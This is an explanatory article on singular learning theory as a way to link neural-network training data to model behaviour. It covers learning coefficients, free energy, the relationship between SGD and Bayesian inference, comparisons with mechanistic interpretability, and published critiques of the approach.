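# Singular learning theory as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability: from training data to model behaviour

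## What the approach claims and what "without reading internals" means

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of Bayesian statistics, founded by Sumio Watanabe, that relates what a statistical model learns to the geometry of its errors. Since about 2023, a small group of AI safety researchers has applied SLT to neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI systems, to work out how training data determines what a network does. They work alongside mechanistic interpretability, the larger and better-known effort to explain networks by examining their internal parts.

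Researchers in mechanistic interpretability ask what the numbers inside a trained network represent and how the network uses them to reach an answer, while researchers in the SLT programme ask which data made the network behave as it does and what other data would have changed that behaviour. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions in passing that some image classifiers recognise fish by human fingers, because so many photographs of fish show an angler holding one. An interpretability researcher would look for the part of the network that responds to fingers and test whether removing it changes the label. An SLT researcher would measure which photographs led the network to associate fingers with the fish label, and would expect a network trained with less weight on those photographs to behave differently.

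### Weights, loss and the posterior

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Given an input, it computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and turns the last layer into an output. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations vary with the input. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each possible next token.

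Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Pythia-1B, a language model with released weights from 154 points in training, has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) measured each component separately.

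To train a network, a developer draws examples from a training distribution, q, and computes the network's loss on them. For a language model, the loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The average loss over q, as a function of all the weights, is the loss landscape. Each point is a possible network, its height is that network's loss, and training ends near the floor of a valley.

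Some changes to a trained network's weights leave its loss unchanged. For example, many networks use units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If every weight leading into such a unit is multiplied by ten and every weight leading out of it is divided by ten, the network computes exactly what it did before. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, point to this symmetry as a reason why the size of a single weight often means nothing. Statisticians call a model singular when, at some settings, its weights can change in certain directions with no first-order effect on the predictions. Classical statistics mostly assumes that models are not singular. Watanabe concluded that a parameter in a singular model has no unique role, so checking the parameter cannot settle whether the machine learned what its designer intended. SLT researchers therefore study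 the whole neighbourhood of weight settings that do about as well as the trained one.

They describe that neighbourhood with a posterior, a probability distribution over weight settings that favours those with low loss. In its local form, confined near one trained network, its density is proportional to

exp( −nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² ).

Here w* stands for the trained weights, w for any other setting, and Lₙ(w) for the average loss of that setting on n training examples. The number β, an "inverse temperature", sets how strongly extra loss lowers the density, and γ sets how far the distribution may spread from w*. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used nβ = 300 in *Patterning in Practice* when sampling on a network of nine billion weights. At that value, ignoring the distance term, a setting whose loss is 0.01 higher than that of w* has e⁻³, or about a twentieth, of the density at w*. A setting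 whose loss is 0.1 higher has practically none. Moving along a flat direction, where the loss stays the same, lowers the density only through the distance term.

Nobody can compute this distribution in full for a large network, so SLT researchers sample from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at the trained weights and takes gradient steps with random noise added. This produces a set of slightly altered networks, and the researchers report averages or covariances over that set.

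### The tools of mechanistic interpretability

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as splitting a network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing that hypothesis. The first step is difficult because individual neurons and attention heads, the obvious parts to choose, often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them bad units of explanation.

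The usual remedy is to look for features, meaning directions in the space of activations that each stand for one thing, such as a language or a style of formatting. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Once researchers have matched a feature to a concept, they can edit the model's behaviour by switching that feature off. SteerRM, which Wang and colleagues use as their main comparison, applies this method to a reward model (a network that scores answers so that other models can learn from the scores). It suppresses the features that track Markdown formatting while the model runs, so that answers no longer score higher just because they are nicely formatted.

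A probe is a simpler tool, a linear formula fitted to predict a quantity from the activations, such as how many brackets are open at that point in the text. As Ji and colleagues explain, a successful probe shows only that the quantity is present. To find out whether the network uses it, a researcher has to intervene. In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs and sees how the predictions change. The results depend on the replacement value, and ablation can miss a role that several components share, because the others still perform it when one is removed. When interventions show that a set of components carries out a computation together, researchers call the set a circuit.

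The induction circuit is the standard example, and both research communities use it often. If a text contains the surname Marlow, which the model splits into the tokens "Mar" and "low", and "Mar" appears again later, the best guess for the next token is "low". Two attention heads in different layers produce that guess. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about the preceding token into each position's vector, so the vector at "low" records that "Mar" came before it. In the later layer, an induction head at the second "Mar" compares the current token with the preceding tokens recorded at all earlier positions. It finds a match at "low" and copies that token forward, which raises the probability that the model predicts "low" next. Ablating the previous-token head leaves the induction head with no records to match against. Since the matching works for any pair of tokens,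 the circuit also completes names that never occurred in training.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the corresponding pattern in text in *Structural Inference*. A pair of tokens u, v occurs, followed by any text, and then u, v occurs again. In general, v must follow u no more than 5% of the time, so that v is predictable from the repetition rather than from ordinary usage. They studied the pattern in a two-layer transformer with three million weights and no MLPs. The account of the two heads explains how the network completes "Marlow", but not which text led the heads to form. On that question, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes the earlier work's finding as a coupling between induction patterns in the data and the induction circuit in the model.

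### From data to behaviour

*You Are What You Eat*, a position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), sets out the programme's argument. Data shapes the loss landscape, which in turn influences, through the training process, which internal structures form. Those structures determine what the model does on new inputs. The paper also notes that fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning from human preferences both work, in effect, by changing the data that the model trains on. Developers adjust the data and test the model's behaviour, with little knowledge of what happens in between.

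Some links in the chain are better supported than others. The claim that data shapes the loss landscape follows almost directly from the definition of the loss. The loss is an average over the data distribution q, so changing q changes the loss, and the only open question is where and by how much.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) gives the name Structural Bayesianism to the hypothesis that the landscape tracks internal structure. Wang and Murfet reason, roughly, that weights that play no part in a prediction can vary without harming it, and that if two parts of the network can compensate for each other, their weights can vary together. The ways a trained network's weights can vary without harming its predictions should therefore reflect how work is divided inside the network. This seems plausible, though the geometry can leave out information about the structure. Ji and colleagues, who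 are sympathetic to the idea, note that a change in the geometry is not enough by itself to identify which computation changed.

Another gap between theory and practice is that Watanabe's theorems mostly concern Bayesian inference, while real networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In Bayesian inference, the posterior settles on solutions that combine low loss with simplicity, which is measured by a number called the local learning coefficient. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that SGD need not find the weights that are most probable under the posterior, and Wang and Murfet call the correspondence a hypothesis rather than a theorem, with some theoretical and experimental support. Someone who samples around a finished network can still use the posterior as a principled way to perturb its weights, however the network was trained. But predicting which solution training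 will find, or what retraining on altered data will yield, requires SGD to behave at least roughly like Bayesian inference.

The claim that structure determines behaviour rests on underspecification, meaning that training data often leaves several solutions equally good. Wang and Murfet study a network that classifies strings of brackets. One solution checks that the brackets nest properly, while another checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. If both classify every training string the same way, the loss cannot distinguish them, even though they disagree about ")(". It is almost a truism that the difference must lie somewhere in the weights. The contestable claim is that measurements made near the trained weights, largely on the training distribution, can predict how a model will treat inputs unlike any in that distribution.

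Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss two objections to the approach. The first is that trial and error may be enough for safety, since machine learning has come this far with almost no theory of how structure leads to generalisation. They reply that tinkerers built steam engines without thermodynamics until rising pressures led to fatal accidents and made the theory necessary. The second objection is that such a theory may be out of reach. They reply that SAEs have already found interpretable structure in large models, but admit that the degree of understanding safety requires may still prove intractable. The steam engine example is a fair argument for wanting some theory, but only experiments can give us reason to think that SLT is the right one.

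### Three kinds of access

No SLT tool works from the outside, by asking a model questions and studying its answers, although the phrase "without reading internals" could suggest this. It helps to distinguish three things a researcher can do with a network.

**Reading activations** means running the network on chosen inputs and recording or editing the intermediate numbers. Probes, SAEs and ablation are all methods of this kind. A person or an automated system then has to work out what the numbers mean.

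**Perturbing a named component.** The researcher picks out a subset of the weights, usually one attention head, freezes everything else at its trained value, and draws many nearby settings for that subset alone. Baker and colleagues did this for each of the 16 heads in their small transformer. They write the weights as w = (u, v), with v inside the component and u outside it, and track

φ(w) = δ(u − u*) · [L(w) − L(w*)].

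The factor δ fixes the weights outside the component at their trained values u*, and the bracket gives the extra loss from changing the component's weights. A quantity like φ, computed from the weights and averaged over the posterior, is an observable. A susceptibility is how much that average changes when the training distribution shifts slightly. Computing the susceptibility of a single head or the learning coefficient of a single component requires this kind of access.

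The researcher needs to know which weights make up the head, but not what the head does. Still, choosing heads as the units borrows an assumption from mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues warn that one head may serve several purposes, in which case measuring each head separately will blend them.

Some methods randomly perturb all of a network's weights together and record only the losses, without singling out any component. Researchers estimate the learning coefficient of an entire model from these samples. They also use them to compute the loss kernel of Adam and colleagues, which is the covariance between the losses on two inputs. When the same random changes raise both losses, the network probably handles the two inputs with shared internal mechanisms. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) likewise uses a covariance over sampled weights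 to express a training example's influence, which is how far the model's behaviour would shift if that example counted for more or less.

Susceptibilities can take this loss-only form too, since their definition doesn't require a component. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), the observable is always the loss on some dataset. Wang and colleagues, studying reward models, track losses on sections of a benchmark and use the susceptibilities to reweight the training data, a procedure called patterning. Their measurements aren't tied to any particular head or layer, whereas Wang and Murfet had earlier patterned a small language model through its individual heads. The form of perturbation that patterning needs therefore depends on the observable.

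Even the loss-only tools require full access to the model. Each draw changes the weights, and SGLD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights, which is computed by working backwards through the activations. The calculation uses the internals at every step, but nobody has to interpret them. The sampler also needs examples from the training distribution, because the loss on them defines the posterior. Customers who can use a model only through a company's interface cannot run these tools, and if the weights and training data are both secret, only the developer can.

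The first two kinds of access are closely related. Ji and colleagues point out that changing a head's weights affects the rest of the network only through the head's output. Inserting the changed output into the original network gives identical predictions, so every perturbation of a component is equivalent to some intervention on activations. In an ablation the researcher chooses the replacement value, whereas in sampling the loss landscape determines which changes are likely, though the researcher still controls how far the samples spread by setting β and γ.

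### Where the programme came from

Watanabe developed the theory over more than two decades for statistics, not AI safety. Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne with a background in algebraic geometry and logic, established the research agenda for applying it to AI safety, according to the announcement that launched Timaeus. Timaeus is a nonprofit founded in October 2023 to apply SLT to alignment, with Jesse Hoogland as executive director and Murfet as research director. Its announcement also lists a conference on SLT and AI alignment in Berkeley in summer 2023 and further meetings in Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford that autumn. Timaeus reported in 2024 that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of weights. Murfet left the university in early 2025 to work at Timaeus.

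*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey of several theoretical approaches, describes this approach as having grown out of the mechanistic interpretability community. Hoogland and Murfet also both co-authored the review by Sharkey and colleagues.

Wang and Murfet gave Timaeus as their affiliation in January 2026, but by September, on the reward-model paper, they gave Resolution. Resolution is a nonprofit that researchers from Timaeus founded with members of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Murfet and Hoogland are on the founding team, and the research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. The nonprofit launched as Sequent and changed its name two weeks later, after learning that a startup already had that name. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the new name refers partly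 to the resolution of singularities, the technique Watanabe's proofs depend on, which rewrites a singular shape in a nonsingular form. *Open Thread 445*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that carried one of Resolution's job advertisements, says that Resolution has merged with Timaeus and is approaching 30 staff. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has committed $108 million, and a further $52 million is conditional on hiring and computing needs.

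SLT is only one part of Resolution, which also includes work on supervising very capable models, game theory and other subjects. Resolution's launch post says SLT might show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for.

Much of the research on these tools comes from one group of co-authors, including Baker, Wang, Hoogland, Murfet and Adam. For most of the results, they developed the method, ran the experiment and interpreted the outcome. Ji, Wang and Sun, at the University of California, Los Angeles, are outside this group, so their comparison with an independently identified circuit is stronger evidence than another success from within it.

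## What the theorems say about which solutions are favoured

In the survey *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the data. Watanabe's theorems answer the related question of where a Bayesian posterior concentrates as the number of training examples grows. This depends on each solution's loss and learning coefficient, both of which a researcher can in principle work out without knowing what any part of the network does.

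### Regular and singular models

Wang and Murfet call a statistical model regular if different weights always give different predictions and every small change in the weights alters the predictions at first order. The second condition means that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to each direction of change, is positive definite. All other models are singular. Fitting a straight line to scattered points is a regular problem, since any change to the slope or intercept gives a different line.

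Neural networks break both conditions. Which positions an attention head draws on depends on the product of two weight matrices, the query matrix and the key matrix. Multiplying the query matrix by an invertible matrix and making the opposite change to the key matrix leaves the product, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) counts k² independent flat directions of this kind for matrices with k columns, all of them in use. Some symmetries create no flat directions. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer leaves the predictions unchanged, but the reordered weights are a separate point in weight space, with no flat path leading to them.

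Other flat directions exist only at particular weight values. In a toy network with two weights in a chain, f(x) = uvx, changing u alone leaves the output the same only when v is zero. A solution that leaves parts of the network unused has more freedom to change its weights in this way than one that needs every part, which is the intuition for treating this freedom as a kind of simplicity.

### The learning coefficient

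To measure the freedom around a trained network w*, consider all the nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds that of w* by at most ε, and let vol(ε) be the volume they fill. For losses that are analytic (equal to their own power series near each point), Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives the rule for how this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero:

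vol(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, the whole number m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. The multiplicity has a much weaker effect than λ. A few small cases show how these numbers arise, with every weight restricted to between −1 and 1.

| Extra loss | Weights | vol(ε) for small ε | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
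| w⁴ | 1 | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | about 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| u²v² | 2 | 4ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁² + … + w_d² | d | constant × ε^(d/2) | d/2 | 1 |

At ε = 0.0001, w can be at most 0.01 from its best value if w² ≤ ε, but up to 0.1 away if w⁴ ≤ ε. The loss (u + v)² depends only on the sum of the weights, so the two weights count as one. The loss u²v² is that of the toy network uvx when the correct output is always zero. Its settings with no extra loss form a cross made of the two axes. Each arm of the cross contributes an ordinary strip, and the widening where the arms meet contributes the logarithm. The last row is the regular case, where λ is half the number of weights, but λ can be far smaller in a singular model.

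Wang and Murfet also describe λ as the number of bits needed to specify a setting that halves the remaining extra loss. Each halving of ε cuts the volume by a factor of about a million (2²⁰) if λ is 20, and about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) if λ is 50.

Few losses are already products of powers, but a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964 guarantees that a change of coordinates can turn any analytic loss into one locally. Watanabe's proofs rely on this theorem. Each new coordinate appears to some power k in the loss and some power h in the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume. The coefficient λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/k among the coordinates. For u² + v², substituting u = s and v = st gives a loss of s²(1 + t²) and a stretching factor of s. For s, k = 2 and h = 1, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with d/2 for two weights.

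Finding the right coordinates is very hard in general. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) lists the models with known exact values of λ, including mixture models, three-layer perceptrons and deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear units. The paper also gives the first algorithm that handles every polynomial loss in two weights. For networks of practical size, researchers estimate λ by sampling.

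### Free energy and the choice between solutions

The posterior mass in a region U of weight space, before normalisation, is

Z(U) = ∫ exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral runs over U, n is the number of training examples and φ is the prior, the distribution over weights before any data. Suppose that the best setting in the region is w*, with loss L. A setting with extra loss K contributes e^(−nL) times e^(−nK). The second factor is close to 1 when K is well below 1/n and close to 0 when K is well above it, so the integral is roughly e^(−nL) multiplied by the volume of settings with extra loss under 1/n. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume rule gives

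Z(U) ≈ e^(−nL) · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1),

and minus the logarithm of this is the free energy:

F(U) ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

The one-weight case is easy to check, because the integral of exp(−nw²) over the whole line is exactly √(π/n), which shrinks as n^(−1/2). A full proof must also account for the random difference between the loss on a finite sample and the average loss over the training distribution. Watanabe showed that, under certain conditions, this difference adds only an error that stays bounded as n grows, provided that L in the formula is the loss on the sample.

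Statisticians had long used the same formula with d/2 in place of λ, calling it the Bayesian information criterion. Watanabe explains in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) that this version fails for overparameterised singular models. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), he had proved that a computable criterion has the same expansion as the free energy even when the model cannot represent the true distribution. This earlier result matters more for language models, since no setting of their weights reproduces the true distribution of human text.

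Subtracting two free energies gives the posterior's odds between two solutions A and B. Leaving out the smaller terms,

log( p(A) / p(B) ) ≈ n·(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A)·log n.

When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient, and does so more strongly as n grows. When their losses differ, the loss term grows in proportion to n and the coefficient term only in proportion to log n, so the posterior eventually favours the solution with the lower loss. At smaller n, a simpler but less accurate solution can hold most of the posterior. Watanabe calls this trade-off internal model selection.

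Suppose that A has λ = 20 and a loss 0.001 higher than that of B, which has λ = 50. The log odds in favour of A are then 30 log n − 0.001n, using natural logarithms. They peak at about 279 at 30,000 examples and fall to zero at about 386,000. The changeover is abrupt. The odds are still about 230 to 1 in favour of A at 380,000 examples, but about 44 to 1 against it at 390,000. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes such jumps at critical sample sizes as a feature of singular models that regular ones lack, since a regular model's posterior settles into a normal distribution around one point. The exact location of the jump is less certain than its existence, because the formula omits a constant that depends on the prior. A constant of 10 would move the changeover by about 11,000 examples.

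### What the coefficient predicts about new examples

Watanabe also proved that when a Bayesian learner predicts by averaging over its posterior, its expected error on new examples, measured as extra loss compared with the true distribution, is approximately λ/n. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, summarises this result in a comment on Joar Skalse's 2023 essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. With 10,000 examples, the expected error is 0.002 if λ is 20 and 0.005 if λ is 50. A regular model with a million weights has a λ of 500,000, which gives 50. The result therefore explains how a model with far more weights than examples can predict well if its λ is small.

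The λ/n term follows from the free energy formula. The learner's expected loss on the next example equals the expected rise in free energy when that example is added to the data. This rise is L + λ·(log(n + 1) − log n), or about L + λ/n.

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) treats free energy and generalisation loss as two measures of how well a model suits its data, and they can favour different solutions. In the example above, a learner confined to solution A would have an expected loss of L_A + 20/n, and one confined to B would have L_B + 50/n. B predicts better once 30/n falls below 0.001, at 30,000 examples. The full posterior still favours A until 386,000 examples, because free energy adds up the losses on all the earlier examples, including the many on which A did better. Between those two sample sizes, an ideal Bayesian learner would keep the simpler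 solution, A, although B would do better on new data.

The theorem also assumes that the new examples come from the training distribution. Two solutions can agree on every input in that distribution and differ elsewhere, as the two bracket classifiers do on ")(". In that case, λ/n does not measure how well either solution would do on the inputs where they differ.

### The same network has different coefficients on different data

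λ depends on the training distribution as well as the architecture, because the loss does. Consider a model with one weight, f(x) = w²x. If the data come from the line y = 0, the extra loss is proportional to w⁴ and λ is 1/4. If they come from y = x, the extra loss is proportional to (w² − 1)², which is approximately 4(w − 1)² near w = 1, and λ is 1/2.

Varadarajan and colleagues worked out a realistic version of this for one attention block in a network that reads graphs. They froze everything except the query and key matrices and took the training labels from a "teacher" block of the same design. The teacher's rank, r, is the number of independent comparisons its two matrices make. With d rows and k columns in each matrix, they found

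λ = r(2d − r)/2 + [ (d − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋ ] / 2,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For d = 64 and k = 16 the block has 2,048 weights, so the classical value would be 1,024. The formula gives 896 when the teacher uses all 16 comparisons, 590 when it uses four and 480 when it uses none. An identical block therefore counts as simpler when the data demand less of it. The result holds at solutions where the unused columns are zero, and it needs inputs varied enough to reveal any change in the product of the two matrices.

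This dependence makes the theory relevant to training data. Wang and Murfet point out that if a developer can find data that raise the coefficient of an unwanted solution without changing that of the wanted one, the posterior will shift towards the wanted solution.

### From the posterior to gradient descent

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply internal model selection to networks trained by SGD by assuming that gradient descent after t steps favours the same solutions as the posterior would for some number of examples n, where n increases with t. In practice, as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes, this means treating the neighbourhood of each point along the training path as one of the solutions a Bayesian learner would choose between.

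There is some theoretical reason to expect SGD to resemble sampling from a Bayesian posterior. SGD computes each gradient on a small batch of examples, so its steps are noisy. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt et al., 2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size, which first moves towards a minimum and then bounces around near it. With the right settings, the distribution of the weights it visits approximates a posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives a similar correspondence for small steps and small batches, on the assumption that the noise changes only slowly as the weights move. Larger steps act like a higher temperature, which spreads the distribution out, and using the full dataset for every step removes the randomness.

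The noise in SGD does not fit these assumptions well. Smith and Le note in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) that SGD would amount to Langevin sampling if its noise had the same strength everywhere and in every direction. When a network trained with squared loss fits every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero, so the noise vanishes at the solutions whose relative probability is in question.

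Larsson studied the simpler case of evenly spread noise and how it would move a process among solutions that all have zero loss. The two-weight loss u⁴v² shows the mechanism. Its solutions form a cross, with λ = 1/2 along the line v = 0 and λ = 1/4 along the line u = 0. If the process starts on the line v = 0, the noise keeps pushing it a little way up the sides of the surrounding valley, but never out of it. At any given height, the valley is wider near the crossing, so on average the process drifts towards the crossing, more strongly as it gets closer. Once there, it moves onto the line u = 0, where λ is lower, and stays on it.

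For general analytic losses, Larsson derived a candidate for the limiting motion in which the process always moves from solutions with less freedom to solutions with more. This suggests why noisy training might find low coefficients without performing Bayesian inference. But Larsson did not prove that the actual process converges to the candidate. The result also concerns the loss on a fixed dataset in the limit of small steps, while Watanabe's theorems concern growing samples, and it doesn't extend directly to the uneven noise of real SGD.

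#### Experiments that compare the two

Wang and Murfet support the correspondence mainly with an experiment from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). Mingard's team trained a small network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images, and repeated the training from up to a million random starting points. After each run, they recorded the labels the network gave to 100 test images. They counted two networks as having learned the same function if they gave the same 100 labels. About 10³⁰ such functions are possible, and a large network can express all of them while fitting the training set perfectly.

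Mingard and colleagues then estimated how often each function would appear if, instead of training, they drew weights at random and kept only the draws that fitted the training set. That frequency is the function's Bayesian posterior probability. Direct sampling would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a standard approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. The functions found by both methods accounted for 97.7% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the approximate posterior. For the most common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% with the Gaussian process. They found similar correlations with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on images of clothing and with a recurrent network on film reviews.

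Agreement within a factor of ten is impressive when the possible probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude, but it supports a narrower claim than internal model selection requires. Mingard and colleagues counted only networks with perfect training accuracy, so the experiment involved no trade-off between loss and simplicity, and they did not measure learning coefficients. The tasks had two classes and at most 100 test examples. They also used a Gaussian process to approximate the posterior of a finite network, and they acknowledge that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences between Bayesian and SGD-trained networks when sampling finite networks directly.

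Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a closer test of the trade-off, in which Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to perform linear regression on examples in their input. The networks first approached a general solution, then moved to one that memorised the training tasks and had a higher estimated coefficient. The free energy formula predicts this order as n grows, although other accounts of training also predict that simple solutions come first. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning*, researchers have verified the posterior's jumps in small Bayesian models, but their connection to stages in SGD training remains a conjecture.

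Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who has measured learning coefficients in small networks, argued in the discussion of Skalse's essay that the difference between SGD and sampling matters more than many people realise. He gave the example of networks trained to add numbers on a clock face (modular addition), which sometimes memorise their training set even though a general solution exists. Skalse answered that the memorising solution has some posterior probability, so a Bayesian learner would sometimes find it too, and asked whether networks memorise more often than the theory predicts. The thread contains no measurement that would settle this. Skalse, who co-authored the Mingard experiment, considers gradient descent close enough to Bayesian sampling and does not count the gap among his objections. Murfet said he probably considers the gap larger than Skalse does.

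### How large does n have to be?

The theorems describe the limit of infinite data, but even a perfectly Bayesian learner would have only a finite amount. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts that the free energy formula is exact for a fixed network once n is large enough, but points out that in the worst case the required n could grow exponentially with the number of weights. The formula also depends on exact flatness. If the true loss differs even slightly from the singular one a theorist assumes, the limit will usually be that of an ordinary regular model, apart from flat directions built into the architecture.

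A loss of w⁴ + 0.01w² illustrates the problem. The two terms both equal 0.0001 at |w| = 0.1, and below that the second is larger, so in the limit of infinite data λ is 1/2, as for w² alone. But the posterior on n examples is concentrated on settings with extra loss around 1/n, so with far fewer than 10,000 examples it behaves as if λ were 1/4. A measurement at realistic n would give a number close to 1/4, which describes the landscape correctly at that scale but isn't the coefficient in Watanabe's theorem.

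Vaintrob gives two cases in which he thinks the singular description fails for Bayesian learning itself. The first is modular addition, where one analysis, confirmed by experiments, found that the free energy depends to first order on a fixed contribution from every neuron, and no single point in weight space controls it. The second is approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The theory makes a clean prediction if some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent components) are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, most of these values fall off gradually, with no gap between large and small. By his calculation, treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

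In the discussion of Skalse's essay, Murfet says that experiments must decide whether the limit is informative. He reports that the free energy formula worked well at surprisingly low n in small models, but leaves open whether it does so for large language models. Vaintrob admires much of Timaeus's experimental work. He argues that quantities such as susceptibilities rest on general facts about posteriors and do not need the singular limit. If he is right, a failure of the asymptotic theorems would undermine predictions about which solution is favoured, but not the measurements researchers take around a trained network.

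Skalse also objects that the theorems require the loss to be analytic, which it generally isn't for networks whose units output zero for negative inputs. He compares two losses that are each zero along a cross. For an analytic loss such as u²v², the region around the crossing point slowly comes to dominate the area where the loss is below ε as ε shrinks. The central square that reaches 0.1 from the crossing in each direction contains about 42% of that area at ε = 10⁻⁶ and about 69% at ε = 10⁻¹². For the loss min(|u|, |v|), which has a sharp crease along each arm, the share stays at about 10% however small ε becomes. Skalse does not think this is fatal, since smooth functions can approximate the creased ones, but it weakens the hope of understanding a network through a few highly singular points.

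### Does a low coefficient pick out the right function?

Skalse's main objection concerns the meaning of "simple", and it would stand even if gradient descent were Bayesian and the data unlimited in the required sense. A low learning coefficient means that many nearby weight settings do about as well. People usually expect a model to generalise when it has learned a simple function, meaning one with a short description. The theorems don't connect this kind of simplicity with a low learning coefficient.

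He illustrates this with a model that has 15 weights and learns polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Skalse argues that a model given the single data point (1, 1) will be biased towards x⁴ over the constant function f(x) = 1, which is simpler and the natural guess. On this argument, x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient because it needs only one weight and leaves the most freedom in the others.

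The example doesn't quite work as stated. With one data point, the loss depends only on f(1), and a change in θ₁ always changes f(1), so λ is 1/2 at every exact fit. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients of the polynomial, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ whether its true value is 0 or 1. Both x⁴ and the constant function then have λ = 5/2 and differ only in multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant.

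A small change repairs Skalse's example. In the model f(x) = ax⁴ + b³, data from x⁴ give an extra loss that behaves like (a − 1)² + b⁶, so the learning coefficient λ is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Data from the constant function 1 give λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The more complicated function has the lower coefficient because of how functions happen to depend on the weights in this model. Murfet was unsure which solution had the lower coefficient in Skalse's version but readily agreed that some model of this kind exists.

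Skalse concludes that the theorem on generalisation shows only that a learner does well relative to its own built-in prior. That is reassuring if the prior matches the problems people want solved, but the theorem cannot establish whether it does. He believes that neural networks do have a bias towards simple functions, and that low coefficients probably correlate with simplicity in practice. But he argues that these assumptions explain generalisation by themselves, and that the algebraic geometry adds nothing. He would rather study the map from weights to functions directly.

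Forré replied that the learning coefficient already depends on this map, as well as on the data distribution and the prior. This is correct and explains the results in the polynomial examples, but it does not show that the map in a neural network favours functions that people would call simple. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus called the example pathological. He argued that the interesting flat directions in neural networks appear only at some settings, such as when two neighbouring linear pieces of a function line up and the boundary between them can slide freely, and that simpler functions have more of these. Another commenter offered an argument closer to a proof. Suppose a network with three hidden units generated the data and a network with four is trained on them. The spare unit can duplicate one of the others and share its output in any proportion, which creates flat directions that would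 not exist if fitting the data required all four units. Data from smaller networks therefore lead to lower coefficients. Skalse accepted that this could become a theorem, but pointed out that it assumes small neural networks describe the world well.

Hoogland's reply and the spare-unit argument make it plausible that λ tracks simplicity in neural networks, but neither shows that the simplest solution is the one a developer wants. In the bracket task, for example, merely counting the brackets is a simple rule. A researcher who knows the coefficients of two solutions can estimate which one the posterior favours, but needs some other method to find out which rule each solution follows.

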